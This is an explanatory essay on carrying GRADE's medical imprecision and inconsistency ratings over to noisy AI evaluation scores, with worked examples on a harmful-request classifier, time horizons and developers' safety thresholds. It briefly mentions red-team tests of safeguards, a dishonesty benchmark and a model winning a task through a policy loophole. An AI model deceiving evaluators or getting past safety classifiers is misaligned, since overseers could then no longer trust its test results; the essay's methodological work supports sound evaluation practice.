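# Rating imprecision and inconsistency in noisy AI evaluation results

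## What certainty ratings are and what AI evaluations measure

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most common system in medicine for rating how certain the findings of a body of research are. An informal group began work on it in 2000, when health organisations used many competing schemes to grade evidence. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it.

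An AI evaluation consists of a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for putting them to an AI model, and a way of scoring the answers. Companies and governments base safety decisions on these scores, many of which are noisy. Two of GRADE's reasons for doubting evidence resemble problems with these scores. Imprecision is like the uncertainty in a score based on too few questions, and inconsistency is like the disagreement between scores from different testers. If the two ratings carry over to AI evaluations, people who read the results will have a common scale for doubts they now judge by intuition.

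### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

A GRADE rating applies to a body of evidence about one outcome, not to a single paper, so one set of studies can earn different ratings for different outcomes. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's reviews of health research, gives an example from trials of compression stockings on long flights. In nine trials with 2,637 passengers, stockings cut symptomless blood clots to about a tenth of the usual rate, and the certainty rating is high. The rating is moderate for clots in surface veins, because the plausible effect ranges from a large reduction to a small increase. It is low for swelling, because the trials used an unvalidated measure and the people taking the measurements knew who had worn stockings.

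The rating expresses confidence in a statement about the true value. In the Working Group's definition, certainty is how sure one is that the truth lies "on one side of a particular threshold, or in a particular range". There are four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies usually starts at low, because people who chose a treatment may differ from those who did not in ways that no later adjustment removes. The rater then goes through five reasons for rating down:

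- Risk of bias: flaws in design or conduct push the results away from the truth in a systematic way.
- Indirectness: the studies examined different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
- Publication bias: researchers or sponsors left unwelcome results unpublished.
- Imprecision: random error leaves the estimate too uncertain.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.

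Raters usually lower the certainty rating by one level for a serious problem under one heading and by two for a very serious one. They can also raise it, mostly when sound observational studies find a very large effect.

Imprecision is uncertainty from random error, caused by having few participants or few events. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), part of a series that restates the essentials of GRADE, judges imprecision mainly by whether the confidence interval crosses the threshold. A flawless trial can still be imprecise if it is small, and adding patients makes it more precise.

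Inconsistency, which statisticians also call heterogeneity, is a difference between study results that chance does not account for and that raters cannot explain. If raters can explain the difference, for example because a drug works in sicker patients but not in healthier ones, they can report a separate result for each group, give each its own rating, and rate neither down for the difference. Adding patients does not remove inconsistency, and contradictions between large trials are harder to attribute to chance than contradictions between small ones.

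The same evidence can be both imprecise and inconsistent. In another of the handbook's examples, five trials with 897 children tested whether probiotics shorten the diarrhoea that antibiotics cause. Probiotics shortened it by 0.6 days on average, with a plausible range from 1.18 days down to 0.02 days, or about half an hour, which is too little to matter to a patient. The results also varied widely between trials, and sampling error could not explain 79% of that variation. The raters lowered the certainty by one level for imprecision and one for inconsistency, from high to low.

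Rating certainty requires judgment. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* says that two people may look at the same evidence and reasonably reach different ratings. Schünemann and colleagues recommend that two people rate independently and then agree, and Cochrane requires a written justification for every level by which a rating is lowered. These practices show where raters disagree, though they don't eliminate the disagreement.

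### From test items to a reported score

Suppose a government institute wants to know how often a model can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Its staff first collect 60 test items, each a single question or task. They cannot draw the items at random from a complete list of software flaws, because no such list exists, so the selection depends partly on their choices. It also depends partly on chance, since another team with the same instructions would have collected a different 60, some of them easier.

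Item sets are often small. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* tells developers that 20 to 50 simple tasks are a great start, because early changes to a product tend to have large effects that a small test can detect. That reasoning suits a team improving its own software but does not help an evaluator whose model is close to a danger threshold.

Good practice can shrink the set further. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends using separate items for adjusting prompts and for calculating the final score. It suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. With a benchmark of 200 items, that leaves 40 to 60 for the reported score.

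Next the staff choose the configuration, which covers everything about how the model is run. They write the prompt and pick a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and take many steps. They also set how much the model can reason before answering and the temperature, which controls how random its output is. The company that hosts the model matters too, since the same model can perform materially differently on different hosts. Much of this work is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the ability it has. Scores can understate that ability if the staff keep the default settings, or overstate it if they tune too much on the same test items.

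The model then attempts the items, and one attempt at an item with the settings unchanged is a run. The Network and Anthropic both call this a trial, but in medicine that word means a whole study, so "run" is clearer. The same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully prevent this, because other sources of randomness remain, such as how a host batches requests.

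A grader scores each attempt. It may be a program that checks whether the exploit worked, a human expert, or another model that follows a written marking scheme. A model grader can give the same answer different marks at different times. Any grader can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 got the customer a better result by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

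The staff still have to combine the marks into one number. If a model succeeds on 75% of its runs at some item, the chance that three runs out of three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 98%. All three figures are correct for the same behaviour, but they measure different things. The 42% reflects whether a user can rely on the model every time, the 75% how it does on a typical attempt, and the 98% what an attacker could get out of it by trying repeatedly.

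Results therefore vary by chance with the items, the runs and sometimes the grader. They also depend on the evaluators' choice of configuration, type of grader and method of combining scores. Using more items and more runs reduces the variation due to chance, but it does not average out the effects of these choices. For example, a thousand runs with a poor prompt only measure very precisely how the model performs with that prompt.

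A whole AI evaluation, in which one evaluator uses one set of items under one protocol, corresponds to a single study in medicine. All the evaluations that bear on the same claim together correspond to a body of evidence.

### Standard error and confidence interval

Say the model solves 12 of the 60 tasks, with one run on each. The score is 20%. A different 60 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. The usual formula, which NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) reviews, divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. (NIST is the American standards agency.) For items marked 1 or 0, with a success rate p over n items, this becomes

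SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.2 × 0.8/60) ≈ 0.052,

or 5.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 10% to about 30%. If many teams each collected 60 tasks from the same supply and built an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. (The formula is an approximation, and a bad one when the score is close to 0% or 100%.)

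Suppose the institute claims that the model succeeds at fewer than 20% of such tasks. Half of the interval lies above 20% and half below, so the score doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. For example, solving 48 out of 240 gives an interval of roughly 15% to 25%.

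NIST distinguishes two meanings of "true success rate". Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider population of similar items. The simple formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Using data from 22 models, NIST shows that two models can differ reliably on a fixed benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to tell them apart on the wider population. Safety claims nearly always concern that wider population rather than the 60 tasks tested.

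The interval also leaves out the effect of changing the configuration. It covers only chance variation in which items were sampled and in the single run on each. If a second team builds a better scaffold and the same model solves 24 of the 60 items, the new score of 40% falls well outside the first interval, even though the first team calculated that interval correctly.

### Why a shared rating would be useful

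Some of the most closely watched numbers in AI have these weaknesses. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, estimates "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the estimates rest on only about 230 tasks and are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. The estimates also depend on how METR fits a curve to the results, and other reasonable methods lower them by up to 35% for recent models.

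The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the interval for one earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could set an upper limit on its ability. METR warns on its chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

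Developers already express such doubts, but they have no common rule for doing so. In a 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 stayed below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty. A GRADE rater would have left the risk estimate where the evidence put it and lowered the certainty rating to reflect the added doubt. When a single rating combines risk and certainty, readers cannot tell which of them has changed.

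Outside readers have to guess how much to discount an evaluation result. One takes a 20% score at face value, another ignores it because 60 tasks seem few, and neither can show the other how far to trust it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a clean result from a benchmark of feasible size is real evidence of safety when the harm in question would occur above a certain calculable rate, but that no feasible benchmark is large enough for rarer harms. It therefore considers it an overcorrection to dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, as some readers do. If this is right, readers should discount each result according to the claim it is used to support, rather than trust or distrust all of them.

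The table sets out a proposed correspondence between the two fields. It is an extension of GRADE, not guidance from the Working Group.

| What a rater finds in the AI evidence | Nearest counterpart in medicine | Rating it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Few test items | Few patients or events | Imprecision |
| A score without a confidence interval | A trial report without one | Imprecision |
| Different results with different prompts, scaffolds or graders | Trials with different doses or procedures | Inconsistency, if unexplained |
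| Different results from different evaluators | Trials that disagree | Inconsistency, if unexplained |
| Different scores when the same evaluation runs again unchanged | Measuring the same patient twice | Not yet settled |

Variation between repeated runs is hard to classify. It averages out over more runs, as random error does, which suggests imprecision. But two different published scores for the same model on the same items look like inconsistency. Rating down for both would count one problem twice. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn of the same danger in medicine, where some risk-of-bias checklists include items that belong under imprecision.

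### Whether a system for treatments can carry over

GRADE was developed around comparisons. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) describes its task as summarising "the comparative evidence about alternative care options", such as a drug against a placebo. Many AI safety claims state only that a model succeeds at more, or fewer, than some share of tasks, without comparing it to anything. Under *Core GRADE 4*, studies without a comparison group start at low certainty, and raters almost always move them down to very low. Applying GRADE literally would therefore rate nearly every capability evaluation very low before anyone had looked at its numbers.

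The reason for the rule does not apply to these evaluations, however. Without untreated patients for comparison, doctors usually cannot know what would have happened without the treatment. GRADE makes an exception when they do know. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and perforation of the bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. Such injuries hardly ever happen by themselves within a given month, so a plain count gives high certainty. A capability score resembles that count, since software flaws are not exploited unless there is an attack. The resemblance holds only if the model cannot get the answers some other way. The International Network lists cases in which models found the answers online or in solution files left in the test environment, and such successes are not evidence of the ability. The exception also does not cover comparative claims,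 such as that a model helps a novice more than a search engine does, which need a control group.

GRADE's definition of certainty covers accuracy measures and associations as well as treatment effects. Schünemann and colleagues also point to work that applies GRADE to prognosis, where the goal is to estimate how often an event occurs in a group of patients, which is the same kind of quantity as a success rate.

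The comparison with randomised trials is weaker on sampling. In a trial, the random allocation of patients justifies how the confidence interval is calculated. A benchmark usually has no such step, so its interval depends on assuming that the items were drawn at random from a larger pool. Evaluators often make that assumption, as NIST observes, but it can be wrong. The International Network warns that automated scoring favours whatever a machine can easily mark. If the 60 tasks were chosen because they were easy to mark, adding more tasks of the same sort narrows the interval around the wrong quantity. That problem belongs under indirectness, and rating down for imprecision does not account for it.

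For this reason, a verdict on imprecision and inconsistency alone is not a GRADE rating. The Working Group asks anyone who claims to use GRADE to consider all of its domains, and it discourages "modified GRADE approaches". Only the deductions for imprecision and inconsistency can be carried over to AI evaluations, each of zero, one or two levels and each with a written reason. In medicine, the starting level depends on whether treatment was assigned at random, so it can't be used to set the starting level for an AI evaluation. Evaluators can work out the deductions without settling the starting level, because they count levels down from wherever the rating starts.

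## Fixing the claim and the threshold before rating

Whether a score is precise enough depends on the claim it is used to support. A score of 20% with a confidence interval from 10% to 30% is precise enough to show that a model fails more than half the tasks of a certain kind, but not that it fails more than three quarters of them. In GRADE, raters judge how certain a specific claim is, so they can't start until someone has fixed the claim. Two raters with different claims in mind can give the same score different ratings without either being wrong.

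### How GRADE users choose what to rate

In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt and colleagues have reviewers choose a threshold before judging imprecision. The threshold can be either the null, the point at which a treatment makes no difference, or the minimal important difference (MID), the smallest change in an outcome that patients perceive as important. Reviewers use the null to judge whether a treatment has any effect and the MID to judge whether the effect is large enough to matter.

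The reviewers then combine the studies into one estimate. They need this estimate in absolute terms to compare it with the MID, because a treatment that halves a risk might lower that risk from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%. Finally, they check which side of the MID the estimate is on and rate how certain they are that the true effect is on the same side. They rate their certainty in an important effect if the estimate is larger than the MID, and in little or no effect if it is smaller.

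Trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia show how the choice of threshold can change the rating of the same evidence. The drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval of 6 to 52. Reviewers who use no effect as the threshold do not rate down for imprecision, because the whole interval lies on the side of benefit. Reviewers who set the minimal important difference (MID) at 10 deaths per 1,000 do rate down, because the true effect could be as small as 6. With an MID of 5, they would not.

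That view is a value judgment, which Guyatt and colleagues say should reflect the values of patients or the public. Reviewers can sometimes avoid making it by choosing the null as their threshold, but not always. *Rating certainty when the target threshold is the null*, by Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues, discusses seven trials of stricter blood pressure targets. Among 9,595 patients, the estimated difference in deaths was zero, with an interval from 10 fewer to 10 more per 1,000. Rating certainty in a benefit would be misleading because the estimate doesn't show one, so the reviewers should instead rate certainty in "little or no effect". To do that, they must decide how large an unimportant effect can be. If they set the limit at about 5 deaths per 1,000 in either direction, the interval extends past both limits and they rate down.

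Zeng and colleagues also describe three small trials of knee exercises with a total of 122 patients. The two kinds of exercise differed by 0.03 points on a ten-point pain scale, with an interval from 0.37 points lower to 0.76 points higher. Earlier research estimated the MID for pain at one to two points, so the reviewers have no reason to rate down, even though the sample is far smaller than the 9,595 patients whose results were too imprecise for the claim being rated there.

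### Four kinds of claim about an AI system

GRADE's guidance covers treatments and medical tests, so applying these steps to claims about AI extends it. Suppose a company puts a classifier in front of a model to read each request and block the harmful ones. Testers send 60 disguised harmful requests, and 12 (20%) get through. The interval again runs from about 10% to 30%. The table shows how this one result bears on several claims.

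| Claim | Threshold | Evidence | Deduction for imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 40% of disguised requests get through | 40% | 10% to 30% | No |
| Fewer than 25% get through | 25% | 10% to 30% | Yes |
| The classifier beats an older one, which let 18 of 60 through | No difference | 5 points worse to 25 points better | Yes |
| It misses fewer than 50 harmful requests in every 100,000 requests, if 100 of them are harmful | 50 misses | 10 to 30 misses | No |
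| At least some disguised requests get through | One success | 12 successes | No |

For a claim that a rate stays below a limit, the rater first checks that the estimate is below it. If the company had promised a rate under 5%, the estimate of 20% would exceed the limit. The rater would then rate certainty that more than 5% get through, and would make no deduction because the whole interval lies above 5%. Reporting "low certainty" that the classifier meets the promise would be a mistake, since the evidence shows fairly precisely that it does not.

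Claims that one model or safeguard beats another are the closest to what GRADE was built for, and their natural null is no difference. The interval in the table treats the two tests as separate samples. If both classifiers faced the same 60 requests, comparing their results on each request would usually give a narrower interval and might remove the deduction. A company deciding whether to pay for the new classifier would need an MID as well, such as a drop of five percentage points in the share of requests that get through.

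Judging whether a classifier or monitor is accurate enough is like judging a medical test. In *GRADE guidance 37*, Mustafa, El Mikati and colleagues (2024) tell raters to set thresholds in advance for calling a test very accurate, accurate, inaccurate or very inaccurate, based on how testing affects people. Raters then work out how many true and false positives and negatives the test would produce in a group of people, and compare the intervals around those counts with the thresholds.

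This conversion requires knowing how common the target is. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that misses 20% of them misses about 20, with an interval from 10 to 30. If 1,000 are harmful, it misses about 200, with an interval from 100 to 300. A company that can tolerate 50 misses would conclude from the same test that the classifier is good enough in the first case but not in the second. Neither conclusion would need a deduction for imprecision, because both intervals exclude 50.

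False alarms need their own threshold. Suppose the classifier also blocks 5 of 500 harmless requests, or 1%. An interval suited to such low rates runs from 0.4% to 2.3%, or roughly 400 to 2,300 false alarms among the 99,900 harmless requests. If the company can accept at most 1,500, the claim about false alarms gets a deduction even though the claim about misses does not.

A claim that something can happen needs only one confirmed case, so the width of the interval doesn't matter. A claim that it can't happen is much harder to support. If all 60 requests had failed, a true success rate of up to about 5% would still have been plausible, and more skilled attackers might have done better. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what it can do. Either claim should state how many attempts the model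 gets.

### The items tested or all items like them

A claim must also specify whether it is about benchmark accuracy (here, accuracy on the 60 requests in the test) or generalized accuracy (accuracy on all similar requests attackers might write). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which requests were included in the test.

For a fixed set of items, the only chance variation is run variance, the spread in scores from repeating a run unchanged. For the wider population there is also item variance, which comes from the particular items that the testers happened to draw. Let W be the average run variance on a single item and B the variance between the items' true success rates. With n items and k runs on each,

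SE(benchmark accuracy) = √(W/(nk))

SE(generalized accuracy) = √(B/n + W/(nk))

More runs shrink the term with W, but only more items shrink the term with B.

Two extreme cases could produce 12 successes out of 60. In the first, the same 12 requests get through every time and the other 48 never do. Then W is zero and the benchmark rate is exactly 20%, but the interval for the wider population still runs from 10% to 30%. In the second, every request has a 20% chance each time. Then B is zero and both quantities have an interval from 10% to 30%. One run per item cannot distinguish these cases. If a rater used the zero-width interval from the first case for a claim about all similar requests, that interval would never cross a threshold.

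NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's statistical work, illustrates this with 22 models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions). Models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about small tables and judgments of whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, their scores varied less between runs of the same question but more from question to question. With equal numbers of questions and runs, a claim about those exact questions would therefore have a narrower interval for the table problems than for the logic ones.

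NIST also fitted a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each question. The model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required extra assumptions about the data. Raters should record the method along with the interval, because a threshold that lies inside one method's interval may lie outside another's.

### Where AI thresholds come from

AI developers' safety frameworks are an obvious source of thresholds because they describe the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds, which name a dangerous ability, from risk thresholds, which put a number on the likelihood or severity of harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management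 in aviation or nuclear power. Five large developers have since published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that these still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. It gives no number for "significantly". The threshold for automated AI research does include figures. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Neither figure is an evaluation score, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations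 will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

OpenAI describes in words three tiers for most of its risk categories. Its staff compare test results with performance levels they set beforehand, but its framework does not list those levels. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes "alert thresholds", which indicate that a model may reach a critical capability before the next full assessment. These thresholds can be based on test results and expert opinion, and the description contains no figures.

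xAI used to be an exception. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and the coding company Magic stand out for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) set two limits for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Neither limit appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect in June. It refers instead to risk tiers and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

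Even the old limits did not fully define a claim, because xAI did not specify whether they applied to its own set of questions or to the wider population of similar questions. If a model answered 2 of 100 restricted questions, its score would be well under 5%, but the interval for the wider population would run from about 0.6% to 7%. That interval would call for a deduction only if the limit applied to the wider population. A limit can also be easy to rate but a poor test of safety. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, calls the two limits near-meaningless because meeting them is weak evidence that a model is safe.

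AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, has numerical grades for how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines these grades partly by comparison with a reference system, which is the less safe of the two safest systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that 4% of the reference system's answers are unsafe.

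| Grade | Share of unsafe answers | If the reference is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | At most 2% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | Between 2% and 6% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference | From 6% to just under 12% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 12% or more |

A rater can use these boundaries as thresholds, but all except the first will move if the reference improves over time, as Ghosh and colleagues expect. If the reference fell to 2%, a system that stayed at 3% would drop from Good to Fair. A claim that a system "is Good" should therefore give the boundary as a percentage and the date it applied.

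The boundaries are also based on what available systems achieve rather than how much harm an unsafe answer does, so they are not equivalent to an MID. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises a similar practice in safety frameworks. If developers compare each new model only with existing AI, dangerous capabilities can grow in steps that each look acceptable.

Ghosh and colleagues warn that a system's margin of error can span several grades. They calculated this margin from mistakes by the automated grader, which tends to mark safe answers as unsafe. The reference system's score has the same bias, so much of it cancels out. More test prompts would not correct this bias, so a rater should consider it under risk of bias. Only uncertainty from sampling prompts and from varying answers belongs under imprecision.

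### When nobody has set a number

When a threshold is stated in words, a rater can first check which parts are missing. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* points out that developers often don't specify what they are comparing a model with, or whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons specifies both, covering "meaningful" help for people with a basic relevant technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. The only missing part is how large an improvement must be to count as meaningful, and biosecurity experts could propose a size before a study begins.

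When the MID is uncertain, reviewers need not agree on a single value. Zeng and colleagues suggest using a range from the smallest to the largest plausible value. If the estimate lies clearly outside that range, the exact MID does not affect which claim to rate. They apply similar reasoning to trials of corticosteroids for sepsis, which found 3 more cases of stomach or bowel bleeding per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 5 fewer to 13 more. Reviewers who consider even 13 more cases unimportant can keep the certainty rating unchanged without choosing an exact MID.

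The same approach works for a success rate. If the interval is 10% to 30%, a rater makes no deduction for the claim that the rate is below a limit over 30%, or for the claim that it is above a limit under 10%. For limits in between, the rater makes a deduction for either claim. A rater can publish these ranges and let readers apply their own limits, but the evidence has no single rating until someone picks a limit.

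Defaulting to the null value as the threshold works only for some claims. A comparison has a neutral point where neither system is better, but a success rate does not. Setting the threshold for a success rate at zero changes the claim from "the rate is acceptably low" to "it never happens".

Some thresholds cannot be stated even as a rough range. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The rater should then state which part of the claim is undefined and give no rating, since a made-up number would hide the main source of doubt.

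### Choosing the threshold after seeing the result

GRADE users properly look at the estimate before deciding which side of the threshold to rate, but the result should not affect the threshold itself. A developer who has seen an interval from 10% to 30% can avoid a deduction by setting the threshold at 35%, and a critic can produce one by setting it at 25%. Both could defend their number, and readers could not tell whether the reasons came before the result.

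Zeng and colleagues address a mild form of this problem in medicine. They advise reviewers who choose the null to state in their protocol that they may switch to rating "little or no effect" if the estimate is close to zero. Reviewers who worry about setting thresholds after seeing the evidence can also define "close" in advance.

xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, shows signs of the problem. xAI wrote that the model's MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant. But xAI's limit on dishonesty contained no exception for coding models, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. Such an exception might have been sensible, but readers could give it weight only if xAI had included it before the test.

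Changing a threshold can also be legitimate. Google allows its staff to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if they judge the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical capability. This is reasonable if the test has become too easy to serve as a warning. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat it had in mind, and recorded the change in a public log. In either case, a rater can use the threshold in force when testing began and also report the rating under the new one.

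Raters should also avoid lowering the threshold out of caution on the developer's behalf. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. That is a rule for deciding how to act under uncertainty. If the scores suggest that a model is below the threshold, the rater should still rate the certainty of that claim, and the developer can then decide whether a low rating justifies stronger safeguards. Lowering the threshold beforehand would count the same uncertainty twice.

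Before the first run, the institute testing the classifier might write: "When professional testers send disguised requests for help with software exploits, once each, fewer than 25% get through." The staff would also record the date, who chose 25%, and what harm they expected above that rate.

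## Imprecision from few test items and missing confidence intervals

In the test, 12 of 60 disguised requests (20%) got past the classifier. The confidence interval around that rate includes 25%, so the claim that fewer than 25% get past loses at least one level for imprecision. Raters need further rules to decide whether it should lose more, and to handle tests in which nothing gets past and reports that give a score without an interval.

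### One, two or three levels

Under *GRADE guidelines 6. Rating the quality of evidence* (2011), guideline panels rated down if they would act differently depending on which end of the interval was true. GRADE's rule of rating down when the interval crosses the threshold began as this test. An AI developer can apply the same test by asking whether true rates of 10% and 30% would lead to the same decision about release.

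The number of levels taken off depends on what else the interval includes. Trials in patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, compared a reduced dose of corticosteroids with the standard dose. The reduced dose led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. If the minimal important difference (MID) is 10 deaths per 1,000, that interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so Guyatt and colleagues take off two levels.

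Zeng, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues (2022), in *GRADE Guidance 34*, use two analyses of corticosteroids for sepsis to show when to rate down one level for imprecision and when to rate down two. They set the MID at 0.5 deaths per 100 patients. In the first analysis, the drugs prevented 2.2 deaths per 100, with a confidence interval from 4.1 fewer deaths to no difference. The interval extends only 0.5 deaths past the MID and includes no increase in deaths, so they rate down one level. In the second, which covered deaths within about a month, the interval ran from 4.1 fewer deaths to 0.8 more. They rate down two levels because an extra 0.8 deaths per 100 would be an important harm.

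An interval that crosses only one threshold can also lower the certainty rating by two levels if it crosses by a wide margin. The same drugs caused an estimated 0.5 extra strokes per 100 patients, which is below an MID of one stroke, but the interval extended to 4.3 extra strokes. Zeng and colleagues suggest that reviewers check whether they would be willing to publish the wording that a rating implies. In GRADE's standard wording, a treatment "has" an effect when certainty is high, "likely" has it when certainty is moderate, and "may" have it when certainty is low. Reviewers who would not write that the drugs "likely" make little difference to strokes should lower the rating by two levels.

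Since 2022, reviewers can also lower a rating by three levels. Zeng and colleagues reserve this for intervals so wide that the two ends support very different conclusions. Schünemann, Neumann and colleagues (2022) lower the rating by one level for serious concerns, two for very serious concerns and three for extremely serious concerns. Imprecision alone can therefore lower the rating of evidence from randomised trials from high to very low.

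Deductions for imprecision are common in medicine, so it would not be unusual for an AI evaluation with 60 items to lose a level. Sousa-Pinto, Bognanni and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision*, recalculated 8,703 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews and counted how many of the boundaries between trivial, small, moderate and large effects each interval crossed. When they allowed only for random error within the studies, 57% of the intervals crossed one boundary, 10% crossed two and 2% crossed three or more. Only 32% crossed none, although the median meta-analysis had 1,069 participants.

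### Applying the levels to AI evaluations

The right-hand column of the table extends GRADE. The table's last row concerns the optimal information size, which is the number of participants a single well-planned trial would need.

| Finding | Levels off in GRADE | Example from an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The interval crosses no threshold | None | 12 of 60 requests get through, and the claim is "fewer than 40%" |
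| The interval crosses the threshold | One | The same result, and the claim is "fewer than 25%" |
| The interval includes important benefit and important harm | Usually two | A new classifier may miss 5 points more requests than the old one or 25 points fewer, and 5 points matter |
| The two ends support very different conclusions | Three | A model solves 1 of 3 items, which leaves 6% to 79% |
| The interval crosses nothing, but the effect is implausibly large and the sample is below the optimal information size | One or two | A safeguard cuts successful attacks from 15 of 20 to 3 of 20 |

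The rule for taking off two levels needs adapting because a single success rate doesn't have separate ranges for benefit and harm. One way is to use two thresholds that lead to different decisions. Suppose a company would release the classifier unchanged if fewer than 15% of disguised requests got through, add human review between 15% and 25%, and withdraw it above 25%. The estimate of 20% supports human review, but the interval extends below 15% and above 25%, so either of the other decisions could be right. Zeng and colleagues take off two levels in a similar case, where a treatment's estimated effect is trivial but important benefit and important harm both remain possible.

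METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. A claim that the horizon exceeds 4 hours needs no deduction, but a claim that it lies between 8 and 40 hours would lose two levels because the interval extends well past both limits.

### Intervals for small sets of items

All these steps rely on a correct interval, but the usual formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is often inaccurate when there are few items. It applies the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve however the individual results are distributed. The bell curve fits badly when there are few results and each is scored 1 or 0.

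In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how inaccurate confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are for small test sets. They simulated models with known success rates, tested each on 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results thousands of times to see how much the score varies, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

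The formula fails at the extremes. If a model fails every item, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/n) = 0, and the interval has no width. Near the extremes, the interval can extend below 0% or above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in results from a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. These faults matter for safety because developers hope for scores near zero on tests of dangerous abilities.

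The Wilson interval avoids them. Instead of calculating the standard error from the observed score, it tries every possible true rate, calculates the standard error that this rate would produce, and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors from the score. For a score p on n items, with z = 1.96, the result is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 of 60, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 11.8% to 31.8%, while the usual formula gives 9.9% to 30.1%. The difference is small but can change a rating. The claim "more than 10% get through" loses a rating level under the usual formula but not under Wilson's.

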